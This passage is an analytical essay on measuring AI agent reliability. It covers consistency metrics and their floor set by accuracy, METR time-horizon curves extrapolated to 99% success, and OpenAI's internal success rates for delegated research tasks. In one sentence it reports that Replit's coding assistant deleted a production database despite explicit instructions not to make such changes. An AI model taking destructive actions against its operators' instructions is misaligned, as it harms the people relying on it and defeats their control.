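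A correlation could arise because developers improve both at once. For outcome consistency, however, part of the link is arithmetic. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so if a is an agent's mean accuracy,

outcome consistency ≥ (2a − 1)²

The agent reaches this minimum when it has the same chance of success on every task. Above 50% accuracy, the floor rises quickly:

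| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 0.16 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

Below 50% accuracy, the floor on consistency rises again as accuracy falls, because an agent that nearly always fails is also consistent. Princeton University's *Key Findings* reports that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggests that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. Some of the smaller models' consistency may instead be consistent failure. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, an agent with 12.9% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as the top-ranked agent, whose accuracy is 68.5%. The floor is 0.55 for the less accurate agent and 0.14 for the top-ranked one. Rabanser and colleagues also suspect that consistent failure explains why some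 models are more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions.

The floor suggests a way to take accuracy out of the metric. If C is outcome consistency and F is the floor, then (C − F)/(1 − F) is the share of the variation between passes and failures that depends on the task rather than the run. It is 0 for an agent with the same chance of success on every task, and 1 for an agent that always passes some tasks and always fails the rest. The results on GAIA are:

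| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Adjusted for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Least accurate agent | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Top-ranked agent | 68.5% | 0.84 | 0.81 |

After the adjustment, most of the Gemini models' apparent gain in consistency disappears, and the least accurate agent no longer ties with the top-ranked one. The adjusted figures give stronger support than the published metric to the claim that reliability lags behind capability.

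Error-incoherence, the chance that a rerun of a failed task would pass, equals (1 − C)/(4(1 − a)). Calculated from the same data, it rose from about 14% to 18% for Gemini Pro and from 13% to 19% for Flash. As with the Qwen3 models on reworded questions, the variation between runs shrank but made up a larger share of the remaining error.

Accuracy also affects predictability scores. An agent that reports 100% confidence on every task gets calibration and Brier scores equal to its accuracy. At Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy on GAIA, such an agent would score 0.79 on both, and 0.5 on discrimination if ties count half. Gemini 3.5 Flash itself scored 0.79 on calibration, 0.80 on Brier and 0.57 on discrimination, so its stated confidence was little more informative than a constant 100%. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower on calibration, at 0.63, but this was well above its accuracy of 46.7%,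 and it scored 0.77 on discrimination. The newer model's higher calibration score is therefore no sign of better self-knowledge. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 on calibration with an accuracy of 62.8%, which does suggest better self-knowledge, because always reporting 100% would have given it only 0.63.

High accuracy does not guarantee any such minimum for robustness, trajectory consistency or resource consistency. For example, an agent can do very well on every task as originally worded and still fail on half the paraphrases.

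### Whether enough accuracy makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from accuracy because current agents are far from perfectly accurate. They accept the objection that a sufficiently accurate agent will also be reliable, but only in the limit of perfect accuracy.

For their outcome metric, the objection applies well before the limit. Any agent with 99% accuracy must score between 0.96 and 1. Its overall score would rise too. An agent with 99% accuracy that always reported full confidence would give no indication of which tasks it was about to fail. If it matched the top-ranked agent on everything else, it would still score at least 0.93 overall, compared with that agent's 0.87.

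The difference that the metric was meant to capture remains, though. If Agents A and B from earlier were 99% accurate instead of 90%, Agent B, which always fails the same tasks, would score 1.00, and Agent A, which can fail any task, would score 0.96. Those scores are close, but if an operator gave each agent one task to repeat 100 times, Agent B would have a 99% chance of succeeding every time and Agent A a 37% chance. Pass^k and error-incoherence still separate the two agents, so they are better choices for forecasters who expect high accuracy.

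High accuracy also doesn't limit the damage from the remaining failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database in July 2025 despite explicit instructions not to make such changes.

In their post, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan list the objection among the ways they could be wrong. They think reliability would stop being an issue for high-stakes autonomous work at an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and that agents based on language models are not on track to reach that level. The best average accuracy on the dashboard is 80%, so the study provides little evidence about whether they are right.

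### A linear trend or a fixed time per nine

The three authors also concede in the post that reliability is not necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. Extending the preprint's linear trend would bring agents to 100% reliability in about three years, but they reject this forecast because they expect each additional nine (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) to be about as hard to achieve as the last.

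In the first view the score rises linearly, and in the second the error falls by a constant fraction each year. Both can fit the same recent data. If the score rose from 0.80 to 0.85 over the last year, it would reach 1.00 in three years under the first view. Under the second, it would be 0.94 in three years and would reach 0.99 about 9.4 years from now.

The authors base their expectation on judgement rather than a fitted curve. Comparisons between Gemini models leave the pace uncertain. If the shortfall kept shrinking at the rate between the two Flash models on τ-bench, each nine would take about 3.6 years. At the rate between the two Pro models on GAIA, it would take about ten years.

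Nines of this score also have no clear meaning. Nines of accuracy measure how rarely a system fails, but a reliability score of 0.999 would mean that an average of different kinds of measurement was close to 1. One of these measures whether the agent always takes its steps in the same order. Some of them may never approach 1, and don't need to. The remark about nines is more useful as a forecast of a failure rate, such as the share of tasks on which an agent breaks a rule.

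### Criticism of the study

Finally, the authors say they could be wrong because their choice of dimensions and metrics is partly subjective. They settled the list before running any experiments so that their expectation of slow progress would not influence it. The overall score still depends on the weights, however. Robustness makes up a third of it, and even the agent with 17% accuracy scored 0.92 on robustness, so that third had little room to rise. For the Gemini models, an index built from discrimination and adjusted outcome consistency would show less progress, while one built from calibration and compliance would show more.

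The Princeton researchers also acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they tested each benchmark with a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Another scaffold could change the results.

After comments from reviewers at the machine-learning conference ICML, Rabanser and colleagues considered a title that stressed measurement over definition, but they kept the original. In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues say that for agents, nobody has yet agreed on what counts as a failure, what mix of tasks to expect or what conditions to assume, and they call their metrics a working substitute. A deployer therefore can't use the overall score to work out how many failures to expect in a month.

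*AI's Reliability Gap*, a largely supportive essay, calls the study tentative because it uses only two benchmarks, and notes that nobody yet knows how reliability scales. To strengthen the case, it lists ten recent benchmarks on which leading models do poorly. Only three come with a pass^k figure. Most of the others report accuracy, so their low scores show that the tasks are hard for agents, but not whether agents are consistent.

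For two of those three benchmarks, pass^k can be compared with average accuracy. On a banking version of τ-bench, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 37% of the time and has a pass^4 of about 21%. If it had the same chance of success on every task, its pass^4 would be only about 2%, so its successes must be concentrated on tasks that it passes repeatedly. On TaxBench, a test built from real tax work, GPT-5.5 Pro has an accuracy of about 78% and a pass^5 of about 29%. That pass^5 equals 0.78 to the fifth power, the lowest possible value for that accuracy. Either the model is equally likely to fail every task, which would be surprising, or someone calculated the figure from the average accuracy rather than from repeated runs.

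## METR's time horizons at 50%, 80% and higher success rates

Time horizons are probably the most closely watched trend in AI agents' abilities. Each horizon is defined for a particular success rate, so a forecaster could in principle track the 99% horizon over time, as METR does for 50% and 80%. But METR publishes only those two, and any 99% figure comes from extrapolating a curve.

### From task results to a horizon

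METR's suite has 228 tasks, most in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals, typically about four per task, to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as each task's length. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI agent makes about six attempts at every task, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

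As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the next step is to fit a logistic curve for each agent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person t minutes. The number α reflects the agent's ability, and β is how much the log-odds of success drop each time the task doubles in length. METR picks the α and β that make the observed results most probable, with less weight for tasks from large groups of similar ones. The curve crosses 50% where log₂(t) = α/β, and that length is the 50% horizon, T₅₀. With b = β/ln 2, the same curve is

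p/(1 − p) = (T₅₀/t)^b

If T₅₀ is 16 hours and b is 0.86, the odds of success at a one-hour task are 16^0.86, or about 11 to 1, which is a success rate of 92%. The rate is 77% for four-hour tasks and 23% for 64-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is 3.2 hours.

Time horizons are measured in hours of human work. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work unattended for 16 hours.

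An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. At least two-thirds of the variation in its results therefore came from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. In this respect, GPT-5 is closer to Agent B, which always fails the same tasks, than to Agent A, which can fail any task.

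Nguyen and Fithian found the same across 26 AI systems. When a system attempted the same task several times, its attempts either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If each attempt were an independent draw from the fitted curve, the figure would be about 60%.

### The trend up to November 2026

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's first paper on the subject, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizon followed a similar trend but was roughly five times shorter. Growth has since sped up. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss put the doubling time at about four months in February 2026. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported 3.6 months. The horizon grows 3.3-fold a year with a seven-month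 doubling time and tenfold with a 3.6-month one.

Time horizons grew faster in early 2026 than METR researcher Cotra had expected. In January, Cotra expected the longest 50% horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) raised the year-end guess to more than 100 hours.

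The measurements have become less precise as the horizons have grown. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. It solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks thought to take a person more than eight hours at least once, which left few tasks that could distinguish it from a stronger model. The human times for the longest tasks are also mostly guesses. When METR (2026) announced the current suite, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

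The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, treats each task's human time as uncertain. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were all wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows.

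Past data also can't show what shape the trend will take. Moss fitted four curves that describe METR's results equally well but give very different forecasts. METR says on its website that an exponential curve fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one for models released up to March 2025, and that it has seen no sign of a slowdown.

### The slope behind METR's expectation for 99%

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the trends at 50% and 80% are so alike. Solving the logistic formula for task length shows what this requires:

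T_p = T₅₀·((1 − p)/p)^(1/b)

The 80% horizon is T₅₀ divided by 4^(1/b), and the 99% horizon is T₅₀ divided by 99^(1/b). If b is the same for every model, those divisors are constant, so all the horizons have the same doubling time.

The horizons at different success rates diverge quickly if b drifts. If the 50% horizon doubles while b falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the 80% horizon rises by 65%, which would look like much the same trend on a chart covering several years. The 99% horizon rises by only 6%. If b instead rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the 99% horizon nearly quadruples.

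The similarity between the published 50% and 80% trends is weaker evidence for a constant slope than it appears, because METR calculates both horizons from the same fitted curve, which has only two parameters. Kwa points out in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a note for METR (2026), that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent estimate.

Published pairs of horizons give some idea of b. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relays METR's figures for two OpenAI models, from which the last two columns follow:

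| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Slope b | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.91 | 35 seconds |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.81 | 29 seconds |

GPT-5's horizon was 1.5 times as long as o3's at a 50% success rate and 1.25 times as long at 80%, but its implied 99% horizon was shorter. Sampling error could easily explain the reversal, so it is not strong evidence that GPT-5 was worse at very short tasks. The slopes are too uncertain to support reliable forecasts of 99% horizons.

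The best evidence for a constant slope comes from a comparison across all 26 systems. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a 2026 note for METR, Barry had tried a version of METR's curve in which all models share one slope. Nguyen and Fithian fitted this version and the original to some groups of tasks and tested them on the others. The shared slope predicted better on 11 of 12 measures.

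That is a good reason to use one slope, though it doesn't prove that the slope is constant. Estimating 26 separate slopes adds noise, so a shared slope can perform better even if the true slope drifts slowly with release date. The 12 measures tested overall prediction and the 50% and 80% levels, but none focused on 99%. A contributor to the discussion in *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* had looked for a trend in the slopes and called it noisy.

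Errors in the human completion times also affect the slope. If some tasks listed at ten minutes really take an hour, and vice versa, success will appear to depend less on task length than it does. The fitted curve will then be too flat, and the 99% horizon it implies will be too short.

### Ord's constant hazard and the alternatives

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of going fatally wrong in each minute of a task, counting in human time. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. Success then decays with length as radioactive material does, halving every T₅₀:

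p = 0.5^(t/T₅₀), so T_p = T₅₀·ln(p)/ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it. With no slope that could change, METR's expectation would be exactly right.

But the published horizons don't fit. A constant hazard puts the 80% horizon 3.1 times below the 50% one. METR's first paper found a gap of roughly five times, and GPT-5's was 5.5. These are points on logistic curves and not direct measurements, but they suggest that agents fail short tasks more often than Ord's model allows. A Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts, can accommodate that:

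p = 0.5^((t/T₅₀)^κ)

This is Ord's model when κ is 1. When κ is below 1, the hazard declines as length increases. If the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, κ is 0.70.

The curves in the table below all have a 50% horizon of sixteen hours, the limit of what METR considers measurable. The first two have the 80% horizon that a constant hazard implies, and the last two have an 80% horizon one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

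| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic, same 80% horizon | Weibull, fivefold gap | Logistic, fivefold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 h | 16 h | 16 h | 16 h |
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 5 h 9 min | 3 h 12 min | 3 h 12 min |
| 90% | 2 h 26 min | 2 h 39 min | 1 h 6 min | 1 h 15 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 22 min | 2.4 min | 4.6 min |
| 99.9% | 1.4 min | 3.4 min | 5 seconds | 19 seconds |

The constant-hazard and logistic curves that agree at 50% and 80% give 99% horizons of 14 and 22 minutes, respectively. Results at medium success rates would hardly distinguish the two curves. At 99.9%, their horizons differ by a factor of 2.4.

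The 99% horizon depends even more on the estimate of the 80% horizon than on the choice of curve. Lowering the 80% horizon from 5 hours 9 minutes to 3 hours 12 minutes, a change well within METR's confidence intervals, cuts the logistic 99% horizon from 22 minutes to less than five. On any of the four curves, a deployer who needs 99% success could give this agent only tasks that take a person less than half an hour.

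The Weibull agent, which has a declining hazard, and the constant-hazard agent both fail half of all 16-hour tasks, but the Weibull agent does better on longer tasks and worse on shorter ones. It succeeds on 16% of 64-hour tasks, against 6% for the constant-hazard agent, and on 96.5% of 14-minute tasks, against 99%.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared exponential and logistic curves on problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. The two curves ranked models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper cautions that such curves summarise results on one benchmark and don't describe how a model's reasoning breaks down. Extrapolating to a 99% success rate would require that description.

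### Errors per step and errors per task

Ord's model has a close relative that counts steps instead of minutes. It applies the earlier formula for a run of independent tokens, q^n, to an agent that gets each of n steps right with probability q and never recovers from a mistake. The longest run it can finish with success rate s is

n = ln(s)/ln(q)

At q = 99%, the agent has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, and raising q to 99.9% extends that length to 693 steps. This tenfold increase comes from a gain of less than one percentage point in step accuracy, which might barely show up on a benchmark of short questions. The length that the agent can finish 99% of the time also grows tenfold, from one step to ten.

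Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether accuracy per step stays constant during a run. They gave models the plan and all the necessary facts, so the models only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy per step fell as the run went on. Models were more likely to err when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Making the models larger did not fix this, but models that reason before answering didn't have the problem.

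So the hazard rose during a run in these experiments, while METR's figures suggest a hazard that falls with task length. Both can be true, because METR's curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones and doesn't track when in a task an agent fails. If an agent cannot do certain tasks, some of those will be short, and they will lower its success rate at the short end of the curve. The curve across tasks will then look flat even if errors compound within each one. GPT-5's split between tasks it always passed and tasks it always failed is what this explanation would predict.

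Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, reject exponential decay with length for another reason. They argue that most tokens a model writes are nearly certain to be right once it has enough context, and that errors come from a small number of hard decisions, so success depends on how many hard decisions a task contains.

For example, if a task has 20 hard decisions and the model gets each one wrong 2% of the time, it completes the task 67% of the time. If a task four times as long has four times as many hard decisions, the success rate drops to 20%. If it has only twice as many, the success rate is 45%.

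In this second case, the number of hard decisions grows with the square root of task length, which gives a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.5. By the same logic, the κ of 0.70 from METR's data would mean that a task twice as long has about 1.6 times as many hard decisions. But that holds only if hard decisions alone explain the curve, and a mix of possible and impossible tasks would produce the same curve.

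Arbuzov and colleagues draw their evidence from catalogues of errors. On one coding benchmark, for instance, two types of error accounted for 86% of failures across 14 models. This supports their practical advice to list the recurring failures in a particular deployment and fix each one. It provides little evidence about how task length affects reliability, because a catalogue of failures doesn't show how many hard decisions went right. They leave the share of hard decisions as an unknown in their formulas, and they accept that reliability remains difficult to achieve where the number of hard decisions grows with task length.

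### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and instead estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from the data, using the same relationship for all 26 systems. They found that difficulty rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling at most task lengths, but hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. On all 12 measures, their models predicted held-out results better than METR's curve with a shared slope.

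The correction mattered most for GPT-4-era models, whose 50% horizons fell in or near the flat stretch. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are almost the same. But on all four curves in the table, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a 99% horizon between 2 and 30 minutes.

The logistic curve with the fivefold gap predicts that such a model fails 0.5% of two-minute tasks and 4.8% of 30-minute tasks. If tasks across that range are really about equally difficult, the model fails about the same share of them at every length. If that share is 1.2%, its 99% horizon is less than two minutes, but a slightly better model that fails 0.8% has a 99% horizon of more than 30 minutes.

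METR's expectation of a similar trend may therefore not hold. The 50% horizon passed through the flat stretch years ago, and the 99% horizon may be passing through it now. Nguyen and Fithian point out that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 99% horizon could grow quickly for a few releases and then slow down, while the 50% horizon grew steadily. A forecast based only on the fast period would overestimate later growth.

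Tasks of the same length also vary widely in difficulty, and the curve averages over them. An agent might succeed 99.9% of the time on 95 out of 100 ten-minute tasks and never on the other five. Its average success rate is about 95%, so its 99% horizon is below ten minutes. That horizon would mislead a business whose work resembles only one of the two groups.

### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

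METR says it stops at 80% because an accurate 99% horizon would require many more tasks. These would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and makes human times harder to measure reliably. The estimate would also depend much more on the choice of method and on faulty tasks.

Faulty tasks cap the score, just as wrong answer keys do. If one in 50 short tasks has a broken scoring program, even a perfect agent would score only 98% on those tasks and have no measurable 99% horizon.

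Even the 50% horizon depends on the method used to estimate it. Barry's note for METR describes a mistake in regularization, a penalty that keeps the fitted numbers small. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. *How to game the METR plot* gives an example of a poor fit from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and on none lasting two to four. Those zeros pulled the logistic curve below the observed success rates on the shorter tasks, and the 50% horizon came out at 59 minutes. This problem would affect an estimate of the 99% horizon more, because the estimate would depend partly on results from long tasks even though it concerns very short ones.

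Even METR's 80% horizons are disputed. Moss's title claims they are off by an order of magnitude, which would make them unusable for extrapolation.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes replacing the fixed success rate with human reliability, so that the horizon becomes the longest task at which a model does as well as METR's human participants. This horizon has grown much more steeply than the 50% horizon. It would suit a deployer choosing between an agent and a person, but not one who needs 99% success on work that people often get wrong. METR's participants also had only moderate incentives to succeed at every task, so their failure rate is a lenient standard.

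Instead of using the 99% horizon, a forecaster can fix the task length and track the success rate. Nguyen and Fithian do this by plotting the log-odds of success against release date. On a logistic curve with a constant slope b, each doubling of the 50% horizon multiplies the odds of success at any given length by 2^b. With b at 0.86, each tenfold cut in failures takes about 3.9 doublings, which is 14 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and 27 months at the older doubling time of seven months.

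Both are much faster than the four to ten years per nine implied by the Gemini models' overall reliability scores, though those scores average several measures that have little to do with task length. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, the same curve predicts 97.3% success on 15-minute tasks now and 99.6% after a year of tenfold growth. This forecast relies on the constant slope and ignores the flat stretch, but someone could check it with enough 15-minute tasks, without waiting for METR to build longer ones.

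## OpenAI's internal success rates against benchmark extrapolations

On METR's curve, an agent with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours completes about 97% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes. OpenAI published far lower success rates in 2026 for the work its own researchers gave to agents.

### Unassisted success from March to October 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which came out on 18 November, estimates how often coding agents finish researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates, grouped by how long a person would need:

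| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate doubled in the shorter band and nearly tripled in the longer one. The failure rate fell by a much smaller factor, from 77% to 54% in the shorter band and from 87% to 65% in the longer one.

Success depended at least as much on the kind of work as on its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users).

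In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The October figures are consistent with this, because a system that completes such a task only some of the time can still carry it out. But about two-thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that researchers delegated still failed or needed the researcher to step in.

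Extending the rise from 23% to 46% gives very different forecasts for tasks of two to four hours, depending on the axis:

| Straight line on | Time from October to 90% | Time to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear axis | 13 months | 16 months |
| Log-odds axis | 16 months | 32 months |
| Log-error axis | 33 months | 79 months |

All three lines pass through the same two points, so these data can't help choose between them.

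### How OpenAI counts successes

OpenAI's September 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, describes an earlier version of the method. An AI agent classified the outcome of each task where it could find evidence of the result. OpenAI grouped the tasks by estimated human time and left out those with uncertain outcomes.

Leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes can change the success rate a lot. If 32 of 100 tasks succeed, 38 fail and 30 are unclear, the reported rate is 32 out of 70, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The reported rate would be too high for an agent whose failures are hard to detect.

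Counting only unassisted successes makes the agents look less useful. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, an unassisted rate of 35% would mean that agents and researchers together completed more than 70% of these tasks. Some interventions may also have been unnecessary, since a researcher can step in to save time when the agent would have succeeded anyway.

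OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison of March and October, so forecasters shouldn't treat the September and November figures as one trend.

### Changes in what researchers delegate

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. The rise in success rates could come from stronger models, better choices about what to delegate, or both (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026).

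Suppose that agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving-code tasks, and that researchers delegate only these two kinds. If monitoring grows from 10% of the tasks in March to 40% in October, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. A shift in this direction is plausible, because OpenAI noted in September that the use of agents for monitoring runs had grown markedly since January, when research and infrastructure code dominated.

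The bias can also run the other way, because researchers who come to trust agents may give them harder tasks. OpenAI reported that its researchers were delegating longer and more high-level work. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI could separate better agents from better delegation by running its October agents on a fixed sample of tasks from March.

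### Naam's comparison at 80% success

The writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of task that agents can handle at work. At 80% success, Naam finds, the horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The calculation works like this:

1. Take the company's model and look up its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.
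2. Convert the score into a METR time horizon at 80% success. This comes to about 6.6 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google.
3. Estimate from the company's internal data the length of task at which its agents succeed 80% of the time. This is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.
4. Divide the benchmark horizon by the internal one.

The hours and minutes in these steps are calculated from Naam's ratios. Naam puts the 80% horizon of the strongest model on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 and 177 gives the internal horizons, and multiplying those by 33 and 41 gives the benchmark horizons for the companies' own models.

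Naam also compares the internal horizons with *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI soon automates AI research. The ratios in that comparison are 111 for OpenAI and 114 for Google.

OpenAI's success rates for the two bands allow a rough check. Place each band at its midpoint on a log scale, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draw METR's logistic curve through the two points:

| | March | October |
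|---|---|---|
| Slope b | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The 80% horizon of 16 minutes for October is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios. But the March and October horizons are both extrapolated from much longer tasks, and rounding in the published percentages alone means the March horizon could be anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes and the October one from 12 to 21.

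The 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon may not have grown at all. Naam likewise reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. METR expects horizons at different success rates to follow similar trends, which requires a roughly constant slope, but here the slope seems to have dropped by a third. A change in the mix of tasks could have caused the drop, so the slope for a fixed set of tasks may not have changed.

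The ratio also depends on the success rate Naam chose. If the benchmark 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, as METR first found, then OpenAI's model has a benchmark 50% horizon of about 33 hours. That is 15 times its internal 50% horizon, whereas its benchmark 80% horizon is 33 times the internal one.

### Failures on the shortest tasks

Expressing the same comparison in failure rates shows more about errors on easy tasks. With an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, OpenAI's agents would fail to complete 20% of 12-minute tasks without help. METR's curve for an agent with a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 0.86 predicts a failure rate of 2.3% at that length, so the internal rate would be almost nine times as high.

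Extending the October curve further gives success rates of about 90% on five-minute tasks and 96% on one-minute tasks. These are rough estimates. If the curve for short delegated tasks has a flat stretch like the one Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data, success rates could be nearly the same at one minute and 12 minutes. Either way, agents fail at short delegated tasks far more often than one would infer from a benchmark horizon of many hours.

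### Objections to the comparison

Naam's post discusses three objections: that ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some of the tasks may be impossible.

The choice of index matters because the benchmark horizons are longer than anyone has measured reliably. A 50% horizon of 33 hours is twice the 16 hours above which METR considers its measurements unreliable. For the strongest model on 1 September, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would imply a 50% horizon of about 133 hours. Without ECI, one could assume only that OpenAI's model had reached METR's 16-hour limit. Its 80% horizon would then be about 3.2 hours, or 16 times the internal horizon. So ECI might account for half of the ratio of 33, but a large difference remains.

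If Anthropic is ahead, its lead would affect the ratio of 133 far more than the ratio of 33. The ratio of 133 compares OpenAI's internal results with the strongest model from any company, while the ratio of 33 compares them with a benchmark estimate matched to the model. Anthropic's lead wouldn't explain why OpenAI's agents do worse at work than their own benchmark scores suggest.

Anthropic's agents may still do better on its own work, but its published figures don't measure this. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95%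 confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam criticises the company for these redactions and for releasing less detailed data than OpenAI.

LessWrong user Grendel1209 (2026, *Grendel1209's Shortform*) thinks OpenAI's report should lower confidence in METR's conclusion about Anthropic. The two companies' models are fairly similar, so if the pace at Anthropic had nearly doubled, there should be a visible speedup at OpenAI too. But experiments per researcher at OpenAI had almost levelled off while agent use grew steeply. This evidence is suggestive at best, because computing power limits how many experiments researchers can run, however good their agents are.

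Google's position is closer to Naam's. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It also finds that some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Benchmark designers try to remove tasks that nobody could complete, but researchers may ask for something that can't be done with the available data or tools. Excluding impossible tasks would raise the October curve's 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 26 minutes if they made up 10% of OpenAI's tasks, and to 44 minutes if they made up 20%.

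Impossible tasks can't explain the whole difference, though. Agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours, so at most 54% of those were impossible. For agents to succeed on 80% of the possible tasks of four to eight hours, 56% of all tasks in that band would have to be impossible. The 79% success rate on monitoring means at most 21% of those tasks were impossible.

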